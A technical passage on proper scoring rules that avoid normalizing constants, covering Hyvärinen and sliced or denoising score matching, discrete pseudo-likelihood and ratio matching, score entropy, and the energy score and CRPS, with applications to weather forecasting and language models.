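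### The family of local rules

A local rule of order m depends on the forecast only through the values of its density and the density's first m derivatives at the outcome. The logarithmic score has order zero and the Hyvärinen score has order two. Parry and colleagues looked for all other proper local rules for a single real-valued outcome.

Parry and colleagues start from a condition that every smooth proper rule must meet: a tiny change to an honest report that keeps its total area at one must not change the expected penalty, to first order. They handle the constraint on the area with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the expected penalty would respond if the area could change. Every rule they find is λ times the logarithmic score plus a rule whose multiplier is zero. For this second rule, an honest report meets the condition even without the constraint, and they prove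 that the rule is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the density by a constant does not change the penalty. A local rule therefore avoids the normalizing constant Z only if it has no logarithmic part.

The homogeneous rules of order two are easy to construct. Choose a concave function K, whose graph bends downward, and apply it to the forecast's log-density gradient g. The penalty is

S = K(g) − g K′(g) − K″(g) g′,

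with g and its derivative g′ evaluated at the outcome. Choosing K(g) = −½g² gives the Hyvärinen score, and K(g) = −g⁴ gives 3g⁴ + 12g²g′. If the boundary terms vanish, the excess score is the average of

K(g_q) + K′(g_q)(g_p − g_q) − K(g_p)

over outcomes from the true distribution. The first two terms are the height, at g_p, of the line that touches the curve at g_q. Such a line never lies below a concave curve, so the excess is never negative. For K(g) = −½g², the gap between line and curve is ½(g_q − g_p)², which gives half the Fisher divergence again.

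Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, derived the same rules by a different method. They prove that, for a broad class of smooth positive densities, every sufficiently well-behaved proper rule of order two has this form, except that K may vary with the outcome's location and the rule may include a multiple of the logarithmic score. The class includes all normal and logistic densities and finite mixtures of them. It excludes heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t, although they say that changing the conditions could admit more of these.

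Proper local rules exist for every even order, but the construction yields none of odd order. It builds a homogeneous rule from a function of the density and its first t derivatives. Integration by parts differentiates that function up to t more times, giving a rule of order 2t. If the highest derivative cancels, a function of only t − 1 derivatives produces the same rule, so the order drops by two. At order one, Ehm and Gneiting prove that the logarithmic score is the only proper local rule in their class, apart from terms that do not depend on the forecast. Any local rule that avoids the normalizing constant must therefore use second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models. Derivatives are not defined for discrete outcomes, so local rules for them compare the probabilities of neighboring outcomes.

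### Outliers and a weather comparison

The Hyvärinen score is sensitive to outliers because it squares the gradient. Ehm and Gneiting propose an alternative with K(g) = −ln cosh g, which is close to −½g² for small gradients but grows only in proportion to |g| for large ones. The resulting log cosh score is

S = −ln cosh g + g tanh g + g′(1 − tanh² g).

Suppose a forecaster predicts temperature with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.2 degrees. If its mean is off by 3 degrees, her penalty is about 112 under the logarithmic score, 2,790 under the Hyvärinen score and 0.69 under the log cosh score. If the mean is off by 1 degree, the first two penalties fall to about 12 and 290, but the log cosh penalty is still 0.69. The log cosh score limits the influence of a few bad observations, but it hardly distinguishes large errors from much larger ones.

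Ehm and Gneiting tested these rules on 23,691 temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the spring of 2000. Each forecast started from an ensemble of five runs of a weather model. One statistical method turned each ensemble into a mixture of five normal distributions, and another turned it into a single normal distribution. As a baseline, they used a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the raw ensemble. The table shows average penalties. The Hyvärinen figures are half the published ones, because Ehm and Gneiting define the score as twice the version used here.

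| Forecast | Logarithmic | Hyvärinen | Log cosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of normals | 2.502 | −0.057 | −0.0572 |
| Single normal | 2.486 | −0.059 | −0.0595 |
| Raw ensemble | 21.4 | 5,700 | 0.230 |

All three rules slightly favor the single normal distribution and rank the raw ensemble far behind. The quadratic and spherical scores, two nonlocal rules in the same study, agree. Their agreement is reassuring, but the study is an easy test of the case for avoiding Z because every forecast had a known constant and only one variable. The Hyvärinen average of 5,700 shows how heavily the score penalizes forecasts that are much too narrow.

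### When the guarantee fails

The derivation assumes that the boundary term vanishes. This assumption can fail when outcomes have a lower or upper limit. Suppose the waiting time for a bus has the exponential density λe^(−λx) for x above zero, with a true mean of 10 minutes (λ = 0.1). The log density has slope −λ everywhere and zero second derivative, so the Hyvärinen penalty is ½λ² for every outcome. A forecaster can then lower her penalty by claiming a mean wait far longer than 10 minutes. This happens because the density does not fall to zero at x = 0, so integration by parts leaves a boundary term that the formula omits.

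Parry and colleagues repair the rule for positive quantities by applying the Hyvärinen score to the logarithm of the outcome, which can take any real value. Up to a constant, the penalty in the original units is

x²[(log q)″ + ½((log q)′)²] + 2x(log q)′.

For the bus, the repaired score is ½λ²x² − 2λx. Its expected value is 100λ² − 20λ, which is lowest at the true value, λ = 0.1. The repair in effect multiplies the squared difference between the gradients by x², which is zero at the boundary.

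Other weights work the same way. Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, use a weight that equals one in most of a bounded region and falls smoothly to zero near its edge. They apply it to data from ozone monitors in the eastern United States, where each monitor's location lies in a bounded region but its measurement can be any real number. Their method never computes the normalizing integral over locations.

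The log density must also be smooth. If it could have corners, the rule would not be proper, because a forecaster could lower her penalty by reporting a density she doesn't believe. Suppose she adds a ripple of 500(x − c)² to her honest energy function, where c is the multiple of 0.001 nearest to x. The ripple is never higher than 0.000125, so it changes her density by about 0.01 percent at most. But its second derivative is 1,000 everywhere except at the corners where two arcs meet, so her penalty falls by about 1,000 on almost every outcome.

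Rounding the corners makes the rule proper again, but a forecaster could still fool a checker who has limited data. If she rounds each corner over a width of 10⁻⁹, about one outcome in a million falls on a rounded part and incurs a penalty of about a billion. These rare penalties cancel her gain in expectation, but a sample of 10,000 outcomes has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them. A checker who does not trust the forecaster therefore has to limit how sharply the energy function may bend. Honest modelers have a related problem with piecewise-linear neural networks. The second derivatives of these networks are zero almost everywhere, so the computed penalty reduces to ½|∇E|², which is smallest for a flat density.

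Strict propriety also requires positive densities. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example from Peter Huber in which every density is zero at x = 0. Let h(x) = x⁵e⁻ˣ/120 for positive x, and let the density be αh(x) to the right of zero and (1 − α)h(−x) to the left, so that the outcome is positive with probability α. On each side, α affects the density only as a constant factor, so it drops out of the gradient of the log density. If a positive outcome has a 10 percent chance and the forecaster says 90 percent, her excess Hyvärinen score is zero, while her excess logarithmic score would be 1.76 nats.

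The Fisher divergence determines a density only up to a constant factor on each interval where the density is positive. Requiring the density to integrate to one fixes this factor if there is only one such interval, but if there are two, their relative weight remains undetermined. Ehm and Gneiting therefore limit their class to densities that are positive on the whole real line. This restores strict propriety, but the score can still be insensitive to the weights of two regions if the density between them is very small.

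### Many variables

The Laplacian takes a lot of computation when the energy function is a large neural network. Standard software can find all the first derivatives of the energy in one backward pass through the network, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the energy itself. An exact Laplacian generally takes about one more pass for each variable, so scoring a single 256 by 256 color image, which has 196,608 variables, would take roughly that many passes. *Score Change of Variables* (2024) describes the exact calculation as potentially prohibitive in high dimensions. Hyvärinen's original examples avoided the problem because their second derivatives had simple formulas.

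*Sliced Score Matching* (2019) reduces the cost by comparing gradients along random directions. For a direction v, the penalty is

vᵀHv + ½(v · ∇ log q)²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log q. The software first computes the slope of log q along v, then differentiates this slope along v again, so it never needs the whole matrix. The number of passes no longer grows with the number of variables.

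Suppose that log q has a 2×2 Hessian H with diagonal entries −3 and −2 and off-diagonal entries 1, so that the Laplacian is −5. The direction v = (1, 1) gives vᵀHv = −3 and (1, −1) gives −7, which average to −5. If each component of v is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected sliced penalty equals the Hyvärinen score. A single draw of v gives a noisy estimate when the variables interact strongly. A variant in the same paper reduces this noise by computing the squared gradient exactly and using random directions only for the second derivatives.

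*Score Change of Variables* describes the sliced and original penalties as equivalent up to a constant. This is true for the random signs above, but other choices of v can give some directions more weight. The sliced rule is still strictly proper under the usual conditions if the random directions leave no direction in the space unchecked and have a finite average squared length. When the forecaster is not trusted, the checker should draw v only after receiving the energy function. Otherwise the forecaster could make the forecast accurate only along the chosen directions.

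Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives altogether. The checker adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each outcome x, producing a noisy value y, and charges

½|∇ log q(y) − (x − y)/σ²|².

For a given y, the gradient that minimizes the expected penalty is the average of (x − y)/σ², which equals the gradient of the log density of the noisy outcomes. The rule is therefore proper for the distribution of y, and reporting the distribution of x is no longer the best policy. If x is normal with variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best report has a variance of 1.25. Less noise brings the two distributions closer but makes the penalty more variable, because dividing by σ² magnifies the randomness. Score matching has nevertheless become practical at very large scale. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute the rise of diffusion models, which generate images, audio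 and video, partly to better ways of implementing score matching.

### Honesty without a normalizing constant

Earlier methods for unnormalized models either approximate Z or replace it with easier integrals. Hyvärinen compares score matching with two of them. Pseudo-likelihood scores each variable given all the others, which still requires one integral per variable. Contrastive divergence uses a short random simulation to approximate how Z changes with the model's parameters, and its estimates are generally biased even with unlimited data. Score matching avoids this approximation, and its estimates converge to the true parameters if the model is correct and the average penalty is fully minimized. Hyvärinen acknowledges that contrastive divergence covers more cases, including discrete variables and models with hidden variables that are hard to average over.

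For a checker, the main attraction is that the forecaster cannot gain by manipulating the total. If she multiplies all her weights by 1,000, her Hyvärinen penalty stays the same. The derivation does not use the fact that the forecast density has a total of one, so it also holds for weights whose total is infinite, such as a weight of one for every real number. That forecast has a penalty of zero on every outcome, while an honest forecaster has a negative expected penalty.

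Dawid and Musio call this property of local rules "evading the normalising constant" and also use it to compare statistical models whose constants are undefined. Defenders of the Hyvärinen score conclude that a checker can reward honesty without knowing the normalizing constant Z, trusting the forecaster's value for it, or even assuming that it is finite, provided the densities are smooth and positive and the boundary terms vanish.

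## Local rules for discrete outcomes

For discrete outcomes such as counts, yes-or-no answers or words, local rules replace derivatives with ratios between the weights of neighboring outcomes, in which the normalizing constant Z cancels. In *Concrete Score Matching*, Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022) relate these ratios to derivatives by showing that, on a grid of points, the relative change in probability from one point to the next, divided by the spacing, approaches the log-density gradient as the spacing shrinks.

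### Neighbors and cliques

To set up a local rule, the checker chooses a set of neighbors for each outcome. The neighbors of a count could be the numbers just above and below it, and the neighbors of a list of yes-or-no answers could be the lists that differ from it in one answer. The penalty may depend only on the weights of the actual outcome and its neighbors. Dawid and colleagues show that neighbors are always mutual for smooth, proper, homogeneous rules, meaning that if the weight of y affects the penalty when x occurs, the weight of x affects the penalty when y occurs. The outcomes therefore form a graph, with an edge between each pair of neighbors.

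Dawid and colleagues build rules from cliques, which are groups of outcomes that are all neighbors of one another. They assign each clique a concave function H of its outcomes' weights, chosen so that multiplying every weight by a positive constant multiplies H by the same constant. The clique's penalty for outcome x is the derivative of H with respect to the weight of x, and the total penalty for x is the sum of these derivatives over all cliques that contain x. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the derivatives, so the rule does not need Z.

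To see why such a rule is proper, take one clique with true probabilities p and forecast weights w. The expected penalty is

Σ pₓ ∂H/∂wₓ,

with the derivatives taken at w. Because H grows in proportion to the weights, this sum is the height, at p, of the plane that touches the graph of H at w. As with the continuous rules, this plane never lies below the concave graph, so the expected penalty is at least H(p), which is what an honest forecaster expects to pay.

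Dawid and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Under a mild condition on the neighborhoods, every smooth proper local rule is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus a homogeneous rule, as for continuous outcomes. The homogeneous rule splits into one term per clique. They could not show that each term can always be a proper rule by itself.

### Pseudo-likelihood and ratio matching

The simplest clique is a pair of outcomes with weights a and b. If one of the two occurs, the forecast probability that it is the first is a/(a + b). Two choices of H give familiar penalties for this question:

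- H = −a log(a/(a + b)) − b log(b/(a + b)) has the derivative −log(a/(a + b)) with respect to a, which is the logarithmic score.
- H = ab/(a + b) has the derivative (b/(a + b))², which is the Brier score.

Now take n yes-or-no variables, and let two outcomes be neighbors if they differ in one variable. Each outcome x belongs to n pairs. Let xⁱ be the outcome x with variable i switched. Adding up the logarithmic penalties for the n pairs gives

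S = Σ log(1 + w(xⁱ)/w(x)).

This is minus the logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag introduced in 1975. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of the forecast probabilities of each variable's actual value, given the values of all the others. Adding up the Brier penalties instead gives ratio matching, which Hyvärinen proposed in 2007. Either rule needs only n + 1 weights, which is 101 for a 10 by 10 grid of yes-or-no variables. Computing Z for that grid requires summing about 1.3 × 10³⁰ weights.

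Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, derive both rules and the Hyvärinen score from a single formula. The formula combines a concave function with an operation on the density. For the Hyvärinen score, the operation is differentiation, and for ratio matching, it switches the value of one variable. Pseudo-likelihood usually gives less precise estimates than maximum likelihood, but Nagai and Yano prove that the two are equally precise in large samples for a model of up to three binary variables that interact in pairs.

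The checker can also score larger blocks of variables given all the others. This method is called composite likelihood, and *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Kanamori and Takenouchi, 2016) discusses it. Scoring a block of ten yes-or-no variables requires summing 1,024 weights. If one block contains every variable, the rule is the ordinary logarithmic score and the sum is Z.

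### Four outcomes by hand

Suppose a forecaster gives these weights to the weather today and tomorrow:

| Today | Tomorrow | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 4 | 0.4 |
| Dry | Wet | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wet | Dry | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wet | Wet | 3 | 0.3 |

The checker is given only the weights. Outcomes that differ on one day are neighbors, so the four outcomes form a square graph. If both days are wet, an outcome with weight 3, the neighbors are dry–wet, with weight 1, and wet–dry, with weight 2. The forecast probability of a wet day today, given a wet day tomorrow, is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The probability of a wet day tomorrow, given a wet day today, is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The pseudo-likelihood penalty is −ln 0.75 − ln 0.6 = 0.80, and the ratio matching penalty is 0.25² + 0.4² = 0.22. Neither penalty uses the weight for two dry days.

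Although each penalty uses only part of the forecast, the neighbor ratios together determine all four probabilities. If dry–dry has weight 1, the ratios give weights of 1/4 for dry–wet, 1/2 for wet–dry, and 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 for wet–wet. The weights add up to 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 gives the probabilities in the table.

The same method works on any connected graph, meaning one in which a path of edges joins any two outcomes. Suppose all probabilities are positive and the rule is strictly proper for each pair of neighbors. Then an excess score of zero means that the ratio of probabilities is correct for every pair of neighbors, so every probability is correct. The rule for the whole distribution is therefore strictly proper.

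Persiianov and Korotin (2026) point out in *Discrete Action Matching* that a list of ratios may be inconsistent. In the square, the other route to wet–wet, through wet–dry, also gives 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. If a forecaster published separate ratios for each edge, the two routes might give different results, and no probability distribution would match the ratios. A single energy function for all outcomes rules this out.

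### When the graph splits

Now suppose the checker scores only tomorrow's weather, given today's. The remaining edges join dry–dry to dry–wet and wet–dry to wet–wet, so the graph splits into two parts. A forecaster can multiply both weights for rain today by ten, from 2 and 3 to 20 and 30. Her probability of rain today rises from 50 to 91 percent, but her penalty does not change for any outcome. No amount of data will reveal the error, because the penalty does not depend on the ratio of one part's weight to the other's. Kanamori and Takenouchi prove that the graph for composite likelihood splits in this way whenever some variable is left out of every block.

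Outcomes with zero probability can also split the graph. If the weather is always the same on both days, only dry–dry and wet–wet can occur, and they are not neighbors. A forecaster who gives them 50 percent each then gets the same penalties as one who gives them 90 and 10 percent. Adding an edge between the two outcomes fixes this, but in a large model the checker may not know which outcomes to join.

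A connected graph is not enough for strict propriety if the rule does not compare an outcome with its own neighbors. Kanamori and Takenouchi give an example on the same square, using a rule that compares the neighbors only with one another. The neighbors of dry–dry are dry–wet and wet–dry, so the rule depends only on the ratio of probabilities at opposite corners. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for each outcome with the same weather on both days and 0.4 for each of the other two. A forecast of 0.2 and 0.3, respectively, has an excess score of zero because opposite corners have equal probabilities in both distributions. Adding edges between opposite corners makes this rule strictly proper.

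### Counting fish

In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, the experimenter deliberately removes an edge. To estimate the number N of fish in a lake, she catches a fish at random, tags it, puts it back, and repeats until she has made c catches. The number of times a given fish is caught is approximately Poisson with mean θ = c/N, so the weight of x catches is θˣ/x!. She has no record of the fish that were never caught, so the distribution of the recorded counts leaves out zero. Its normalizing constant depends on θ in a way that rules out an explicit maximum likelihood estimate.

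Let successive counts be neighbors, but remove the edge between 0 and 1. For the pair x and x + 1, with weights a and b, take H = −(x + 1)²b²/(2a). Under the Poisson model b/a = θ/(x + 1), so the pair adds θ²/2 to the penalty for x and −(x + 1)θ to the penalty for x + 1. Let n be the number of different fish caught, and f₁ the number caught exactly once. The fish caught more than once account for c − f₁ catches, and the total penalty is

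nθ²/2 − (c − f₁)θ.

The score is lowest at θ = (c − f₁)/n. Suppose that in 100 catches, 40 fish turn up once, 18 twice and 8 three times. Then n = 66, θ = 60/66 = 0.91, and the estimated number of fish is 100/0.91 = 110. Solving the maximum likelihood equation numerically gives 111.

With the edge removed, the rule does not test the probability of zero catches. The estimate of 44 uncaught fish comes entirely from the assumption that the Poisson formula also holds at zero. If some fish have learned to avoid the hook, the estimate will be too low, and the score will not show the error.

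*A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (Dawid, Musio and Columbu, 2017) used the same function H, with the edge restored, to compare a Poisson model with a negative binomial one. Both models had undefined constants because their prior distributions had no finite total. In the simulations, the average penalty increasingly favored the true model as data accumulated, but some runs still favored the wrong one after 1,000 observations.

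### Yes-or-no questions

For a single yes-or-no question there are only two outcomes, and they are neighbors. The whole set of outcomes is one clique, and finding Z takes one addition. If "yes" has energy 1.20 and "no" has energy 2.05, the probability of "yes" is

e^(−1.20) / (e^(−1.20) + e^(−2.05)) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)) = 0.70.

The checker can then use the Brier score, the logarithmic score or any other proper rule for yes-or-no events. Dawid and colleagues show that any proper rule can likewise be applied within a clique, since normalizing over a clique requires only the weights inside it.

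This works only if the energy function gives one weight to "yes" and one to "no". In a model of a whole river system, the weight of "the river tops its bank" is the sum of the weights of all states in which it does, and that sum can be as hard to compute as Z. Normalizing the conditional probability of one yes-or-no variable, given all the others, still takes only one addition, and pseudo-likelihood and ratio matching use only these conditional probabilities.

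### Recent uses

Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, extended these methods to several variables that can each take infinitely many values. Their discrete Fisher divergence is the mean squared difference between the relative changes in two distributions from each outcome to the one below it. For a single count x with forecast weights w, the corresponding penalty is

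(w(x − 1)/w(x))² − 2w(x)/w(x + 1),

with w(−1) = 0. They used this penalty in place of the logarithmic score to update beliefs about a model's parameters. On 2,000 simulated counts from a generalization of the Poisson model, the result resembled that of standard Bayesian inference, which they could approximate closely because the model has one variable. They warn that this penalty shares the Hyvärinen score's insensitivity to the relative weights of widely separated groups of outcomes.

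The most prominent use today is in discrete diffusion models, which generate text by reversing a process that gradually replaces tokens with random ones or with blanks. To reverse the process, the model needs the ratios between the probabilities of sequences that differ in one token. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, introduced a penalty called score entropy for learning them. If the true ratio is r and the model's ratio is s, the excess is

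s − r + r log(r/s),

which is zero only when s = r. Their models predicted text better than earlier diffusion models and better than GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at similar sizes. *Efficient Sampling with Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes score entropy as the de facto standard for training models of this kind.

Score entropy is also built from pairs of outcomes when all the ratios come from one set of weights. If all edges are weighted equally, each neighbor adds v + log v to the penalty, where v is the neighbor's weight divided by the actual outcome's weight. The table compares score entropy with the older rules.

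| v | Pseudo-likelihood | Ratio matching | Score entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 1,007 |

All three have the lowest expected penalty at the true ratio, but score entropy penalizes an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability far more heavily than the other two do. Persiianov and Korotin chose the pseudo-likelihood penalty, whose slope in log v never exceeds one, to learn ratios between neighboring cell states from mouse embryo data.

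Cho and Wu (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion*, showed that if no neighbor ratio exceeds a fixed limit, the smallest achievable worst-case excess in learning the ratios is roughly proportional to the number of possible outcomes divided by the number of observations. Very large ratios are hard to learn because they involve an outcome much rarer than its neighbor, and the data may contain few or no examples of it. There are far more possible texts than any data set contains, so this result cannot by itself explain why the method works on language. The models must also use regularities to infer the ratios for texts they have never seen.

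## The case for scoring samples with the energy score

Local rules require an energy function or a set of weights, and many forecasters have neither. A weather center, for example, runs its model several times with small changes and gets an ensemble, a list of possible outcomes without a formula for their density. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, needs only such samples, so it avoids the normalizing constant Z.

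Supporters of this approach argue that a forecaster needs to disclose only samples, because people can also use samples to estimate the probabilities they want. If a river overflows its bank in 30 of 1,000 independent samples, the forecast probability is about 3 percent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The standard error is the same whether the model has ten variables or ten million.

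### Two average distances

Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast Q, and let x be the outcome. The energy score is

S(Q, x) = E‖X − x‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where E means the average over draws and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The first term penalizes samples that are far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread. Without this credit, a forecaster would do best by placing every sample at one central point. A forecast that does put every sample at one point gets no credit and pays its distance from the outcome.

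For a single real-valued quantity, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Its usual definition is

CRPS(Q, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier penalty on the question "Will the temperature be at most z?" The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds, so its unit is the unit of the outcome, such as degrees. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued variables.

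### Why honesty is the unique best report

Let Y and Y′ be independent draws from the true distribution P. The excess score is

E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖.

It is not obvious that this is never negative. For one variable, the proof writes distance as a combination of waves:

|u| = (1/π) ∫ (1 − cos tu)/t² dt.

The characteristic function of Q, φ_Q(t) = E exp(itX), records the averages of cos tX and sin tX at every frequency t. The average of cos t(X − X′) is |φ_Q(t)|², and the average of cos t(X − Y) is the real part of φ_Q(t) times the complex conjugate of φ_P(t). Putting the wave formula into all three terms of the excess gives

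excess = (1/2π) ∫ |φ_Q(t) − φ_P(t)|²/t² dt.

This integral is zero only if the two characteristic functions agree, which happens only when the distributions are identical. With d variables, the excess has the same form, but the weight is 1/‖t‖^(d+1) instead of 1/t² and the constant in front is different. The energy score is therefore strictly proper for all distributions with a finite average distance from zero. Unlike the original Hyvärinen score, it works for waiting times, counts and mixtures of discrete and continuous outcomes.

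The rule remains strictly proper if every distance is raised to a power β between 0 and 2. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeat the advice to choose a small β for heavy-tailed data, for which the average distance may be infinite. At β = 2 the rule is no longer strictly proper. The average squared distance from a sample to the outcome is the forecast's variance plus the squared error of its mean, and the credit for spread equals the variance. The variance cancels, leaving only the squared error of the mean, so the spread the forecaster reports doesn't affect her score.

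### Kernel scores

Other measures of dissimilarity can replace distance, as long as the excess can never be negative. The resulting rules are called kernel scores. Suppose the dissimilarity between two outcomes is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. If the forecast gives outcome i the probability qᵢ, the score is then

(1 − qₓ) − ½(1 − Σqᵢ²),

which is half of Brier's original score. The Brier score, the CRPS and the energy score are thus all kernel scores, and a checker can estimate each of them from samples alone. In machine learning, twice the excess of a kernel score is known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy.

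### Fair estimates from a small ensemble

Suppose three samples put tomorrow's temperature at 14, 16 and 21 degrees, and it turns out to be 17. The distances from the samples to the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, which average 2.67. The distances between the three pairs of samples are 2, 5 and 7, which average 4.67. The estimated CRPS is 2.67 − ½ × 4.67 = 0.33.

Statisticians call this estimate "fair". If the samples are independent draws, its average equals the CRPS of the distribution they came from. An older formula also pairs each sample with itself, at distance zero, which lowers the average distance between samples to 3.11 and raises the score to 1.11. This is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each of the three temperatures a probability of one third.

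The older formula gives too little credit for spread when the samples represent an underlying distribution. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the checker draws two samples from her forecast, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting a standard deviation of 0.38. With 50 samples, the best report is 0.96. Under the fair estimate, the best report is 1 with two or more samples.

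With two samples, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A forecaster who can choose the samples can therefore score zero every day by submitting −1,000 and 1,000 degrees. Independent draws from a very wide distribution don't achieve this, because both often land on the same side of the outcome. A checker who does not trust the forecaster must therefore run the sampler with her own random numbers. If she receives only a fixed list, she should use the older formula, which treats the list as the forecast. Under that formula, the best list of two is the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecaster's belief.

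The fair estimate can also miss a bad sample during training. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) point out that if every sample but one equals the outcome, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the last sample lies. They train with an "almost fair" mixture that gives 95 percent of the weight to the fair CRPS and 5 percent to the older formula.

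### Evidence from turbulence and weather models

Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, tested what the credit for spread contributes. Brolly simulated turbulence in an idealized model of the atmosphere and ocean, using a neural network to correct each step for the small eddies that a coarse simulation cannot represent. One version of the network took random noise as an extra input, and Brolly trained it with the energy score over stretches of simulated time. The other had no noise input, so its energy score was the distance between its single prediction and the truth. Each version trained on 100 simulated years.

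Brolly then ran the corrected simulations for another 100 simulated years and measured how far the distribution of kinetic energy across eddy sizes was from the true one. The error was 0.229 without correction, 0.056 with the best noise-free network and 0.0037 with the best random one. The noise-free simulations became too smooth because the flow is unpredictable far enough ahead, and a single prediction then minimizes its distance from the truth by moving toward the long-run average. Random networks still made the simulation unstable when they were trained on stretches shorter than two days.

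The largest success for this kind of training is FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts the weather state six hours ahead from the two most recent states and 32 random numbers. Each state contains about 87 million numbers. In training, the network made two predictions for each example, and its penalty was a weighted average of the fair CRPS over all locations, variables and heights.

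The team compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, on forecasts for 2023 with 56 samples each. FGN had the lower CRPS in 99.9 percent of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, and the average improvement was 6.5 percent. FGN has an advantage in that comparison because it was trained on the CRPS, but it also did better on other measures. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. It also produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, because a diffusion model needs many passes through its network for each forecast step and FGN needs one.

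FGN's training penalty is computed on one number at a time, so it doesn't measure how the weather in one place relates to the weather in another. Alet and colleagues point out that separate models, one per location, could minimize the same penalty while treating neighboring towns as unrelated. Yet FGN captured these relations well. It beat GenCast by 8.7 percent when the team scored regional averages, which test whether nearby locations vary together correctly.

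The likely reason is the design of the network. The same 32 random numbers affect the whole globe, so the easiest way for the network to get every location right may be to learn how locations vary together. A smaller, single-network version, trained only one step ahead, still beat GenCast almost everywhere. This result is stronger evidence for the network than for the rule, because a dishonest forecaster could keep every local distribution correct and scramble the relations between places without raising her penalty.

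Lang and colleagues tested whether scoring many locations together would do better. They trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS, a global model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with the same architecture and the same data from 1979 to 2020. The first used the almost fair CRPS at each location. The second used the energy score of the whole global field, computed separately for each variable. The third used a graph energy score, which computes the energy score on each location together with its 16 nearest neighbors and averages over locations.

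The three versions forecast 2022 about equally well outside the tropics. In the tropics, the graph version did best and the global energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. The ranking stayed the same when the team evaluated the forecasts with either energy score. In a second set of twelve smaller experiments, both the local CRPS and the global energy score left small-scale weather patterns poorly constrained. Scoring large and small patterns separately made the forecasts more realistic, and the weight on each scale mattered more than the choice of rule. These models had a coarse grid of about one degree and short training schedules, and Lang and colleagues caution that finer grids may give different results.

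### A language model without probabilities

Ordinary language models are trained with the logarithmic score. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up that score for speed. Their model, CALM, compresses each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which a decoder recovers over 99.9 percent of the tokens. A network then generates the next vector from the preceding text and random noise. This network does not provide a density for the vector, so they trained it with the energy score, using eight samples from the model for each prediction.

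To compare CALM with ordinary models, they needed a measure that works on decoded text. They estimated the Brier score from two samples x₁ and x₂ and the true continuation y by

1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}.

This is the fair kernel score, apart from sign, scale and an added constant, with dissimilarity 0 for identical texts and 1 for different ones. The team computed it for continuations of one to four tokens and combined the four averages into BrierLM, a measure for which higher is better. For ordinary models, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with the log loss.

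| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Ordinary, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| Ordinary, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |
| Ordinary, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |

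CALM has at most a small advantage for the same training compute. Its advantage is larger when generating text, where CALM-XL comes close to the large ordinary model with 37 percent less computation per token. The gain comes from packing four tokens into each step. With one token per vector, CALM did worse than an ordinary model and needed more computation, which suggests that predicting vectors from samples is a harder way to learn.

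The experiments also support the theory about the exponent. Models trained with β between 1 and 1.75 reached similar BrierLM values, and with β = 2 the value fell to zero. Training failed at β = 0.75, which Shao and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients. The rule is strictly proper at that exponent, so strict propriety does not guarantee that a network can learn from a rule.

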